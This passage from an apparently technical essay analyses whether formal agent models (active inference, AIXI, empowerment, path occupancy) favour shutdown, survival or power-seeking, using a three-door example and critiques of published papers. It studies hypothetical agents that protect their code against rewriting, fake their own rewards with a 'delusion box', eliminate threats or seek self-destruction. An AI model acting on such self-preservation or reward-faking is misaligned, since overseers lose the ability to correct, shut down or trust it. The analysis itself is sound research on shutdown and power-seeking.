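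The free energy principle implies that anything still around has kept to its characteristic states, but not that a given machine will do so tomorrow. Which states count as characteristic also depends on the timescale. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance each day of shutting down for good. Fewer than 3% of such robots would still be running after a year, and the only probability distribution over the robot's states that never changes is one in which it is certainly off. The robot's characteristic state is therefore being on over an afternoon but being off over a century. Friston and colleagues do define existence relative to a timescale, but choosing the afternoon already assumes that survival is characteristic of the robot.

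### How the agent scores its plans

An active inference agent compares its predictions with its built-in distribution of preferences. Kiefer explains that this distribution represents the states a self-regulating system must stay in to persist.

Variational free energy is an upper bound on the surprise of present observations. Expected free energy, despite its similar name, scores plans for the future and isn't a bound on surprise, as *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) points out. The claim that agents minimise expected free energy therefore needs a separate argument. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) gives one for agents that respond deterministically to their surroundings.

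There are two common ways to write expected free energy, G:

- G = risk + ambiguity
- G = −(expected ln P(o)) − information gain

In the first expression, risk is the KL divergence between the distributions of predicted and preferred observations, Σ Q(o) × ln(Q(o)/P(o)), where Q(o) is the predicted probability of an observation and P(o) is its probability under the agent's preferences. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would remain even if the agent knew the true state of the world. In the second expression, the first term is the average surprise of the predicted observations under the agent's preferences, so it is low when the agent expects to see what it prefers. Information gain is how much the agent would learn about the state of the world from the observations. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) proves that the two expressions are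 equal.

For example, suppose a robot's battery is equally likely to be full or empty, and the robot can read one of three gauges. One works, one gives random readings, and one always reads "full". If the robot has no preference between the two readings, the scores are:

| Gauge | Risk + ambiguity | Preference term − information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0 + 0 | 0.69 − 0.69 | 0 |
| Random | 0 + 0.69 | 0.69 − 0 | 0.69 |
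| Stuck on "full" | 0.69 + 0 | 0.69 − 0 | 0.69 |

Lower scores are better, so the robot reads the working gauge. Both formulas penalise the useless gauges equally, but the first counts the stuck gauge's fault as risk and the random gauge's fault as ambiguity.

### Active inference at the three doors

The agent in the three-door example can tell all six outcomes apart, so there is no ambiguity. If it plans its whole route and its moves always work, it predicts a single outcome for each plan. A plan's score is then just −ln P(o), the surprise of that outcome under the agent's preferences, and the agent goes to the outcome it prefers most.

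An expected utility maximiser would make the same choice if its utilities were the logarithms of the preferred probabilities. Across all rearrangements of six distinct preferences, the agent therefore favours each door as often as before, and shutdown is best in 1/6 of cases. Some versions of active inference instead choose plans at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(−G). In this example, such an agent would reach each outcome as often as its preferences specify, so if it gave shutdown a probability of 0.9, it would shut down 90% of the time.

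The answer changes if the agent chooses only the door and chance picks the outcome, with equal probabilities. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, show that the value of a plan is then the entropy of its possible outcomes plus their average log preference. For a door with n outcomes, this gives:

G = −ln n − average of ln P(o)

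Each door gets a bonus of ln n for the variety behind it, which is 0 for shutdown, 0.69 for the small room and 1.10 for the large one. The scores in nats depend on the preferences:

| Preferred probabilities | Shutdown | Small room | Large room | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 for every outcome | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0.69 | Large room |
| 0.9 for shutdown, 0.02 for each of the rest | 0.11 | 3.22 | 2.81 | Shutdown |
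| 0.9 for outcome 2, 0.02 for each of the rest | 3.91 | 1.32 | 2.81 | Small room |
| 0.3 for shutdown, 0.14 for each of the rest | 1.20 | 1.27 | 0.87 | Large room |

An agent with flat preferences takes the large room, and one with a strong preference for shutdown shuts down. If the other five outcomes share the remaining probability equally, the agent chooses shutdown when shutdown's preferred probability exceeds 3/8. The formula treats shutdown like any other outcome, so self-preservation depends on the preferences that the designer or evolution supplies.

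In the last row, the agent mildly prefers shutdown to every other outcome, but the variety bonus leads it to take the large room anyway. It would do the same if any other outcome were its favourite at 0.3, including the two in the small room. When preferences are weak, this model therefore favours the large room more consistently than expected utility theory does. Under expected utility theory, leaving the outcome to chance made shutdown the most common choice.

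Some evidence suggests that people value variety in this way. In an experiment with snacks, *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* found that people tended to prefer an option with more possible outcomes to one with fewer when the expected utilities were similar. The paper describes this as keeping one's options open. But in the three-door calculation, the agent has no options left after it chooses a door. It is more uncertain about what will happen to it but has no more control, since its empowerment would be zero behind every door.

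### The dark room

Critics ask why living things, if they minimise surprise, don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. In the three-door example, shutdown is the equivalent of the dark room. An agent that only wanted its observations to be as predictable as possible would always choose shutdown, because that door leads to only one outcome.

*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes how this problem can arise in an artificial agent. If the agent prefers the transitions that its model of the world predicts most confidently, it favors the actions from which it expects to learn least. The paper's remedy is to adjust a parameter so that the agent prefers actions that would improve its model.

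*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the problem as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as its sensations. A creature whose model predicts food, light and company would find a dark room very surprising, even if nothing in the room changed. Cave-dwelling animals have different models and do live in the dark. Friston admits that this is a deliberate tautology, like the one in natural selection: dark-room agents can exist only if they are able to exist.

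Thornton, the theorist, objects that almost any behaviour then counts as reducing surprise. He imagines four camera robots at a football stadium, each with its own way of assigning probabilities to what it sees. When a pink blob appears, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to see the blob's edge more clearly, and another does nothing. A third wanders off to a tartan flag and stays there, and the fourth recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Clark, the philosopher, points out that someone must still specify the environment and the period over which to take the average.

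Friston's answer explains why animals tend to have models in which they stay alive: animals with other models left fewer descendants. This explanation doesn't apply to a machine whose designer selects for something other than survival. For example, a designer who kept only the robots that switched off promptly would end up with robots whose models predict that they will be switched off.

Sun and Firestone revived the dispute in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). They argue that hunger wouldn't drive a surprise-minimiser out of the room, since someone lying in the dark can predict that they will get hungrier and then die. They accept that an agent would leave if it predicted that it wouldn't linger in dark rooms. But they compare this explanation to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky criticised as an explanation that would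 fit any behaviour.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that organisms make "optimistic predictions", for example that they will have enough glucose even during a famine, and then act to make them true. They argue that their account makes testable claims once we specify an organism's body, its surroundings and its initial expectations about the states it should be in, "given their viability conditions". Everything else should then follow from minimising long-term prediction error. This is a fair defence of the theory as science, but it also makes the conditions for survival an input. Even these inputs don't guarantee self-preservation. Van de Cruys and colleagues explain hunger strikers and martyrs as people whose social or ideological expectations temporarily outweigh their bodily ones.

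In their response, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagine the dark room with a drip, a thermostat and everything else the body needs, and doubt that anyone would stay even then. They argue that if the agent leaves because it optimistically predicts seeing friends or going on hikes, those predictions are just desires under another name. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* makes the related complaint that an agent whose model favoured dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" in seeking one.

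Sun and Firestone also point out that people often predict things they don't want. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may ask friends to keep watch, instead of drinking more to make the prediction come true. Expected free energy can handle this case because it separates the predicted and preferred distributions. An agent can be nearly certain that it will be shut down and still prefer not to be. But anyone who gives this reply accepts Sun and Firestone's main point, that the preferred distribution functions as a desire.

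Kiefer notes that some formulations don't use a separate preference distribution. The agent then prefers whatever its model of the world predicts before it considers any particular action. This looks more like a derivation, but it needn't favour survival. A machine that people had always switched off at night would expect to be off at night, and so would prefer to be off.

### What curiosity adds

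Another reply to the dark-room problem doesn't depend on a preference for survival. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent minimising expected free energy over a long period will leave the room to learn about the world, even if its observations become less predictable for a while. An agent that is switched off learns nothing, so curiosity is also a reason to stay on. It could also be a reason to acquire lamps, sensors and access to new places.

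Curiosity can even outweigh a strong preference for shutdown. Suppose the large room contains a dial that shows which of 20 equally likely facts is true, and the agent that gives shutdown a preferred probability of 0.9 has no preference among the dial's readings, including a blank one. Reading the dial brings an information gain of ln 20, or 3.00 nats, which lowers the large room's score from 2.81 to −0.18. That is below shutdown's score of 0.11, so the agent goes to read the dial. With fewer than 15 possible facts, it would shut down instead.

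An expected utility maximiser would ignore this dial, because the facts have no effect on the outcomes. It does seek useful information, though. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, considers a maze with a reward of 1 in one arm and a penalty of 1 in the other. The agent has two moves and can't leave an arm once it enters. Guessing has an expected value of 0, while checking a sign that shows where the reward is and then collecting it is worth 1. A maximiser that compares whole plans therefore checks the sign. Active inference also assigns value to information that has no use.

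This curiosity is limited because information gain can't exceed the agent's initial uncertainty. *Scene Construction, Visual Foraging, and Active Inference* explains that information gain disappears once new observations no longer change the agent's beliefs. If the agent could return to door one after reading the dial, it would then shut down. In a world that keeps changing, the agent would have more to learn, so it could delay shutting down for much longer.

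Some versions of the model contain little curiosity. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) examines a common class of models in which information gain is the same whatever the agent does, and so can't affect its choices. Curiosity returns if some places give clearer observations than others. It also depends on whether preferences apply to observations or to the underlying states. Suppose the robot with three gauges had preferences about its battery rather than its gauge readings, and preferred full and empty equally. The stuck gauge would then have no risk and no ambiguity, so it would score 0, the same as the working gauge.

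Whether curiosity leads an agent to resources depends on where the information is. In the environment studied in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), the drive to reduce ambiguity draws the agent to food because it can best resolve its uncertainty at the food locations. If the most informative place were a watchtower with no food, the same drive would take the agent away from food.

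Once the agent has nothing left to learn, only risk remains. It will then gather resources if it needs them to bring its predictions closer to its preferences, but it may stop. Suppose an agent prefers to be warm with a probability of 0.99, and its chance of going cold is 10%. Each load of firewood halves that chance. Three loads reduce it to 1.25%, close to the preferred 1%. A fourth would reduce it to about 0.6%, which is further from 1%, so the agent stops at three. A maximiser with capped utility would never stop collecting firewood, and neither would an active inference agent that preferred warmth with a probability of 1.

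Likewise, an agent that prefers to be running with probability 0.99 has no reason to make its survival more certain than that.

### Kapelko's list of instrumental goals

In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) reaches the much more general conclusion that active inference accounts for all the classic instrumental goals he considers. However, instead of expected free energy, he uses a weighted sum of curiosity, empowerment and a third term for the goals of any optimisers that arise inside the system. This objective contains no preference distribution.

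Kapelko supports his conclusion with a table that assigns six instrumental goals to the first two terms. Resource acquisition and freedom from interference come under empowerment, and self-preservation comes under both curiosity and empowerment. Self-improvement, better technology and protecting one's goals from counterfeit success each come under one of the two. He calls this support empirical, but he made the assignments by inspection and reports no experiments. He acknowledges that his definition of agency has weak formal foundations and that nobody has a precise list of instrumental goals.

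Most of these results come from the empowerment term, which rewards having options by definition. Kapelko also starts from the premise that the fundamental goal of any living system is to maintain its own existence, so self-preservation is already assumed before it is assigned to anything in the table.

His formula doesn't reliably produce this behaviour either. Kapelko describes agents that maximise empowerment, but he adds empowerment to a loss that the agent minimises, without saying that its weight should be negative. If the weights on curiosity and empowerment are positive and the third term has no effect, the agent prefers low empowerment and low prediction error. In the three-door example, empowerment is lowest behind door one, and no other door can have a lower prediction error, so an agent following the formula as written would shut itself down.

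## How do learning agents treat their own death or rewriting?

The agents considered so far know what each of their actions leads to, including shutdown. A learning agent has to find this out from experience, but it can't learn from its own permanent shutdown because it observes nothing afterwards. Whether it protects itself therefore depends on how its model of the world represents permanent shutdown, which it has never observed.

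### An agent outside its world

Theorists often study this question with AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any world a computer program could generate. Marcus Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every program that could have produced its experience so far, and drops a program once the program's output disagrees with what it observes. Shorter programs count for more. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times its weight. AIXI follows the policy with the highest score, adding over all the remaining programs:

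Score = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (future reward the policy would earn if q were the world)

No computer can carry out this calculation in full. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes an approximation that learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without knowing the rules.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and its world as two machines that exchange actions, observations and rewards but can't access each other's memory. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating them. The player's character may die, but nothing in the game can change how the player thinks.

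Death is awkward to express for AIXI because its policy turns each history into a next action, and after death there is no new observation to respond to. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that an agent assumed to run for ever can experience only suspensions. If people switched it off for a year, it would notice at most a jump between two observations. They would have to switch it back on before they could give it a very low reward as a lesson.

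### Agents that the world can rewrite

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, weakened the barrier between agent and world in two steps. They began by giving the agent a "delusion box", which lets it replace its own observations with any others it chooses. They then placed the agent's code inside the world, where other things could read and change it. They considered four agents that resemble AIXI but maximise different things:

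| What the agent seeks | Does it use the delusion box? | Does it protect its code? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes, to give itself full reward | Yes, so that the full reward continues |
| A goal, reached as early as possible | Yes, to fake the observations that count as success | Often, but it depends on the goal |
| Correct predictions | Yes, to show itself something predictable | Yes, but the box blinds it to threats |
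| Knowledge of the world | Not consistently | Yes, so that it can keep learning |

The reward-seeking agent starts using the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. If its average reward without the box is 0.5, a probability of two-thirds is enough. The box lets the agent fake its reward while still receiving accurate information about everything else, so it can watch for anything that might rewrite it.

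Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker with a "survival agent", which scores 1 for every step on which its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. In their simple case, the only program that can replace the reward-seeker's code always does the same thing and sets the box to zero. The reward-seeker then gets full reward exactly when its original code is intact, so an optimal reward-seeker behaves just like the survival agent.

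This result depends on what the replacement program would do. If the new program kept the box at full reward, the agent would lose nothing by being rewritten. Bostrom's argument for survival likewise does not apply to an agent if something else would pursue its goals. The result also depends on the agent judging a rewrite by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent judges changes this way and anticipates their consequences.

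When the goal-seeking agent uses the box to fake success, it generally replaces the observations that would warn it of danger. It may therefore seek safety first, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. Or it may pursue the goal in the real world, unless that is so dangerous that the box is the better choice.

The prediction-seeking agent has a similar problem. In Ring and Orseau's example, the agent has a reason to prevent being replaced, because its replacement would pass on real observations, which are hard to predict. But to watch for threats, the agent must turn off the fake observations and accept some wrong predictions.

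The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. The delusion box, which lets an agent alter its own observations, doesn't help because the altered observations contain no information about the world outside the box. The agent protects its code because a broken agent can't choose informative actions, but survival isn't enough, since an intact agent that learns nothing scores badly. Ring and Orseau conclude that this design may suit artificial general intelligence best. But Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that seeks unpredictable observations gets distracted by noise in a random world. The knowledge-seeking agent's objective also gives no weight to the harm its experiments might do.

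Ring and Orseau call their results statements and arguments rather than theorems, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that the arguments about the delusion box aren't complete proofs. The same paper proposes defining utility over the agent's learned model of the world, so that the agent has less to gain by faking what it sees.

### Death as missing probability

AIXI's list of programs includes some that stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all. As a result, the probabilities it assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 100%. For example, it might give one observation a probability of 60% and the only other possible one 30%, leaving 10% for no observation. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets this missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying.

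"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" defines an agent's chance of death as the probability left over when its model's probabilities for what it will observe next sum to less than one. The paper proves that a reward-maximising agent treats this kind of death exactly like a state that it can never leave and that always gives zero reward. The proof adds such a state to the model and gives it the missing probability. The new terms in the agent's expected reward are all zero, so no policy's value changes. The agent therefore acts as if death were worth 0, although nobody wrote that value into its design.

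An agent that knows its environment then compares the reward it expects from staying alive with 0, the value of death. If its rewards are never negative and it can still earn something, it avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If its rewards are all negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

In Turner's theorems, shutdown is a state with its own reward, which can be anything. We can see the difference by letting door one end the interaction, while each of the other five outcomes pays a fixed reward at every step for ever. All the doors take equally long, so the steps on the way don't affect the choice. With distinct rewards and every rearrangement equally likely, the best door is:

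| How the model values shutdown | Shutdown | Small room | Large room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own utility, like any other outcome | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| Zero, and the other rewards are all positive | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Zero, and each other reward is equally likely to be positive or negative | 3% | 39% | 58% |
| Zero, and the other rewards are all negative | 100% | 0% | 0% |

### Why shifting the rewards changes the choice

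In ordinary decision theory, adding the same number to every utility doesn't change which option is best. In the earlier umbrella example, adding 10 to all three utilities changes the scores from 5 and 4 to 15 and 14, so the walker still takes the umbrella. The same is true of rewards over time if every policy runs forever, because adding c to each reward raises the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ).

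If a constant c is added to every reward, a mortal agent collects it only while alive, and the value of death stays at zero. The change therefore shifts a policy's value by c times the agent's expected lifetime under that policy, with later steps discounted. A positive c favours policies that keep the agent alive longer, and a negative c favours those that end its life sooner.

An example from Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, lets us calculate the effect. At each step, an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 1, or a risky one that has a 50% chance of ending everything before it pays a reward of 2. The first step's reward counts for half, the second's for a quarter, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Adding c to both rewards adds c to the first value but only c/3 to the second:

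| Added to each reward | Always safe | Always risky | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Safe |
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | Safe |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Equal |
| −1 | 0 | 0.33 | Risky |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | Risky |

In the fourth row, neither reward is negative, yet the agent does better by taking the risk. Non-negative rewards make it avoid certain death, but not every risk of death.

If the designer represents death as an explicit state and shifts its reward along with the others, the agent's choice stays the same. AIXI's usual aversion to death therefore depends on the convention that rewards run from 0 to 1, which makes death as bad as the worst possible life. If rewards run from −1 to 0, death is as good as the best possible life. A delusion box could then give the agent at most a constant reward of 0, so the agent would be indifferent between using it and dying.

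Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, because they would give an agent a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. Unlike other tripwires, this wouldn't require people to specify a forbidden action and detect it. But they acknowledge that giving the agent a safe way to destroy itself would be difficult, and that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too. It might, for example, provoke people into switching it off.

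### What a survivor believes

AIXI also has to estimate how likely it is to die, and its evidence comes only from times when it survived. Suppose an agent initially thinks its world is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% chance of death at every step, and the two worlds otherwise look the same. After surviving ten steps, it gives the dangerous world a probability of 26%, and after 50 steps only 0.5%. If the world is dangerous, about five in 1,000 such agents survive 50 steps, and each of them is 99.5% sure that its world is safe.

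These agents reason correctly. If half of all agents really did start in safe worlds, 99.5% of the survivors would be right. But an agent in the dangerous world can never get the evidence that would correct it. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, tends to zero however dangerous its world is. The agent may still value survival as much as before, but it sees less and less reason to be careful.

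AIXI may still believe that some things could kill it. If it always avoids jumping off a cliff, for example, it gets no evidence that jumping is safe, and may go on believing that a jump would be fatal. The paper's summary is that AIXI learns that it will live for ever, but not necessarily that it is immortal.

Exploration can also destroy an agent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that explore enough to be sure of eventually acting optimally from wherever they are, in any computable world. Such an agent can't stop testing an action, because one more try might bring maximal reward forever. If it keeps getting chances to take actions that have at least some fixed probability of destroying it, it will eventually be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues prove that, unless near-maximal reward forever is available,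 the agent will end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent would have to lose many abilities before it could no longer harm itself.

AIXI may avoid this by giving up exploration. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a simplified version of AIXI can take a reward of 0.5 at every step or try an action that gives no reward until some unknown step, and possibly never does. At the start, trying the action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed attempt at step 100, another try would be worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying. In active inference, curiosity could give an agent a reason to keep running, but here an agent survives by limiting its curiosity. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor it can trust.

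### Death or ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance*, Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability represents death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match an agent's real chance of dying. A program that stops making predictions may be a bad model, in which case the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next.

One cautious rule assumes the worst possible continuation whenever the agent's predictions run out. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, so the agent behaves as if it might die. But in the example with the safe and risky actions, the lowest reward is 1. The agent assumes it will get at least this much after the predictions stop, which raises the value of always taking the risk from 2/3 to 4/3 and makes it prefer the risky policy. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change this preference,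 because the constant also applies to the assumed continuation. The same gap in the agent's predictions can therefore make it cautious or reckless, depending on how its designer interprets it.

Wyeth and Hutter's most general version of AIXI assigns a utility to every history, including those that end. The designer can then set the agent's attitude to death explicitly by choosing how good or bad each ending is.

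This still leaves the agent outside its world. Wyeth and Hutter review alternatives, including Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) connects Self-AIXI with empowerment. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes further and describes an agent that its environment computes and can modify. In the most extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits in the universe's computation. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this version assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

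A theory of this kind would also have to specify which changes to those bits count as death. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave the definition open. They note that if an agent arranges for a copy to continue its work on another machine, some theories of personal identity imply that the agent has not been destroyed, even if the original never receives another observation.

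## Are the four models independent of one another?

Several researchers have tried to show that models of agency with different origins share the same mathematics. If they were completely right, the four models would be one model written in four notations, and any agreement among them about shutdown would count only once as evidence. But two models can share most of their mathematics and still predict different choices, so whether their agreement counts as independent evidence depends on whether they share the part that determines the choice.

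### Does active inference contain expected utility theory?

Some supporters of active inference regard expected utility theory as a special case of it, a claim Kuhn calls the subsumption thesis. Da Costa and colleagues support it with a simulated maze. One arm of the maze pays $1,000 per step, the other costs $1,000 per step, and a cue at the bottom shows which is which. The agent starts in the middle, has two moves, and can leave an arm after entering it. It is sure to end with $1,000 if it checks the cue first, but ends with either $2,000 or nothing if it tries an arm first.

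The active inference agent checks the cue. The reward maximiser in the comparison makes its first move at random, because every location has an expected immediate reward of zero. A quarter of the time it stays in the middle and learns nothing.

This maximiser looks only one move ahead. A maximiser that compared whole plans would never waste the first move. It would be indifferent between the cue and the gamble only if its utility were proportional to money. Kuhn points out that economists have long used curved utility functions for people who dislike risk. If utility is the square root of the winnings in thousands of dollars, the cue has an expected utility of 1 and the gamble about 0.71, so the maximiser also checks the cue.

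Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the rewards can make the maximiser behave exactly like the active inference agent. This happens if staying in the middle costs $1 and the loss counts as $1,001. They object that nothing determines whether the loss should count as $1,001 or $1,005, and that the choice could matter in complex environments. This is a fair objection to designing agents by trial and error, but because the two agents can behave identically in the maze, their behaviour there can't show which theory describes an agent.

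Kuhn gives the example of a paraglider choosing between two mountains. The path up the first gives a 60% chance of a flight from 1 km, and the path up the second gives a 40% chance of a flight from 1.5 km. Otherwise, the paraglider ends up in a chasm. Both paths have an expected height of 0.6 km and the same entropy, so the active inference agent is indifferent between them. A maximiser that dislikes risk takes the first path, and one that enjoys risk takes the second.

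An active inference agent doesn't always avoid risk, either. If the second path gave a 50% chance of a flight from 1.2 km, the expected height would still be 0.6 km, but the result would be slightly less predictable. The agent would then prefer the second path by about 0.02 nats.

These results assume that the agent's preferred probabilities are proportional to e to the power of the height. If designers could apply any utility function to the height first, active inference could also represent a cautious or a reckless paraglider. Kuhn doubts that such personal utility functions fit the theory's aim of deriving behaviour from physics. Without them, active inference can represent only maximisers whose utility increases linearly with reward.

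### Limiting how much a maximiser can deliberate

Kuhn also derives active inference's objective from expected utility theory, by limiting how much the agent can deliberate. For each action, the agent starts with a default prediction of the outcome, P, and can move to a more favourable distribution, Q. The KL divergence between the two can't exceed a fixed budget. A parameter β turns this budget into a price, so the agent maximises:

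Average utility under Q − (1/β) × KL(Q‖P)

The best Q gives each outcome a probability proportional to P × e^(βU), where P is the outcome's default probability and U is its utility. The agent stays close to its default when β is near 0, but as β grows, deliberation carries less of a penalty and utility mostly determines Q.

Kuhn treats this distribution as the agent's preferences and substitutes it back into the formula. The result no longer contains utilities, and the agent chooses the action whose predicted outcomes have the smallest KL divergence from its preferences. This divergence is the risk term of expected free energy. If the agent can observe everything, there is no ambiguity, so the two objectives are identical.

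The preferences this derivation produces depend on P, which differs from one action to the next. Kuhn assumes, as active inference does, that preferences are the same whatever the agent does, and this assumption matters a great deal for power-seeking. Suppose all six outcomes in the three-door example have equal utility and chance picks the outcome behind each door. Without this assumption, the agent scores all three doors equally, because it gains nothing by deliberating. With it, the agent has flat preferences and so takes the large room. The preference for that room comes from the assumption that connects the two theories, since neither equal utilities nor limited deliberation gives the agent a reason to prefer it.

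The objectives also differ when the agent can't observe everything, because expected free energy then penalises ambiguity and the limited maximiser's objective doesn't. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) finds a related difference within active inference. Without the usual approximations, expected free energy differs from a plain KL divergence by the entropy of the predicted observations.

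### One formula with different terms

*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) expresses several planning methods as a single formula with different entropy terms added. Under the basic formula, the agent looks for a distribution over future events that fits both its model of the world and its preferences. This can make the agent too optimistic, like someone who plans their spending as if their lottery ticket will win. One extra term corrects the optimism and produces ordinary planning for expected reward. Subtracting the entropy of the predicted next states produces a planner that minimises risk. Further terms for the observations produce planning by expected free energy.

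When preferences are flat and chance determines the outcome, the expected-reward planner is indifferent between the three doors, while the risk-minimising planner prefers the large room because its entropy term gives that room the largest bonus for variety. The two planners share most of their mathematics, but only the risk-minimising planner has the entropy term.

*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) separates how an active inference agent forms beliefs and selects actions from the quantity it tries to optimise. For every possible sequence of actions, the agent predicts future states and sensor readings and updates its beliefs about how the world works. A separate function then scores each sequence, and the agent is more likely to choose sequences with higher scores. The paper shows that empowerment can replace expected free energy as the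 score. The agent's expected gain in knowledge, or the amount that earlier sensor readings reveal about later ones, can also replace it.

We can therefore infer little about whether agents will seek power from the fact that they share this method. An agent that already knows the layout of the three doors has nothing to learn, so a score based on knowledge gives it no reason to prefer any door, but an agent with the same beliefs that maximises empowerment takes door three.

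Kiefer argues that the scores all maximise entropy under some constraint. Empowerment favours varied observations, provided the agent controls them. Active inference favours varied states, provided they fit the agent's preferences. A third approach, maximum path occupancy, rewards an agent for taking varied actions and passing through varied states, with no explicit constraint.

Kiefer also discusses a claim that empowerment is a special case of active inference in which every plan is equally risky. In the three-door example, this doesn't hold if plans are scored by expected free energy alone. When risk is equal, plans can differ only in ambiguity, which is zero behind every door, but empowerment differs from door to door. The equivalence requires a broader score that also rewards an agent for spreading its choices over many plans.

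The constraints matter most for self-preservation. Path-occupancy agents stay alive because their designers model death as a state in which nothing varies. Kiefer objects that a more realistic model would treat death as the breakdown of the boundary between the agent and its surroundings, a state with much higher entropy. These agents should then seek death, unless they first distinguish themselves from the rest of the world.

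We can reproduce this in the three-door example by letting chance pick one of four aftermaths of shutdown. If a path-occupancy agent counts variety in states as much as variety in actions, shutdown scores 2 bits and the large room 1.58, so the agent shuts itself down. An empowerment maximiser still takes the large room, because it can't control which aftermath occurs. The two agents agreed about shutdown in the original example only because shutdown had a single outcome.

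### Does universal AI maximise empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi claim that an agent that learns to act optimally in any computable world also maximises empowerment, so it would seek power for its own sake as well as for reward.

They start from Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) designed in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* as an alternative to AIXI's exhaustive planning. Self-AIXI predicts its own later actions from its past behaviour and takes the action with the highest expected reward given that prediction. Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, its expected reward approaches AIXI's. Their definition contains no reward for empowerment, and they don't prove anything about empowerment.

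Hayashi and Takahashi add a term based on D, the divergence between the optimal policy and the agent's prediction of its own policy. They also find D in a formula for free energy, part of which equals D − I, where I is the information that the agent's actions carry into its later history. They reverse the sign to get I − D, and call its maximum variational empowerment.

The reversal makes no difference by itself, since minimising D − I is the same as maximising I − D. But D − I is only part of the free energy. Hayashi and Takahashi define the full free energy as the divergence between the true distribution of actions and histories and the agent's approximation of it. This divergence is zero whenever the approximation is exact, even if the agent has no influence. Minimising the full free energy therefore gives the agent no reason to seek influence.

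They then argue that D approaches zero as the agent learns, so variational empowerment reaches its maximum and AIXI therefore maximises empowerment. But D is never negative, so I − D is a lower bound on I, and reducing D to zero only brings that bound closer to I. Suppose an agent is in the small room, where its empowerment is 1 bit, and D is 0.3 bits. Its variational empowerment is 0.7 bits, and rises to 1 bit as D falls to zero. This improves the estimate of the agent's empowerment in the small room, but gives the agent no reason to prefer the large room, where its empowerment would be 1.58 bits.

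For example, suppose the state behind door one gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other five outcomes give 0.5. The optimal policy takes door one. An agent that learned this policy would reduce D to zero and so meet Hayashi and Takahashi's condition for maximum variational empowerment, but it would be in a state where its empowerment is 0 bits.

The sign of the new term's weight is also inconsistent. It is positive in the main text but negative in one passage of the appendix. The paper describes the term as encouraging optimal actions that the agent had underestimated, but only a negative weight would do this.

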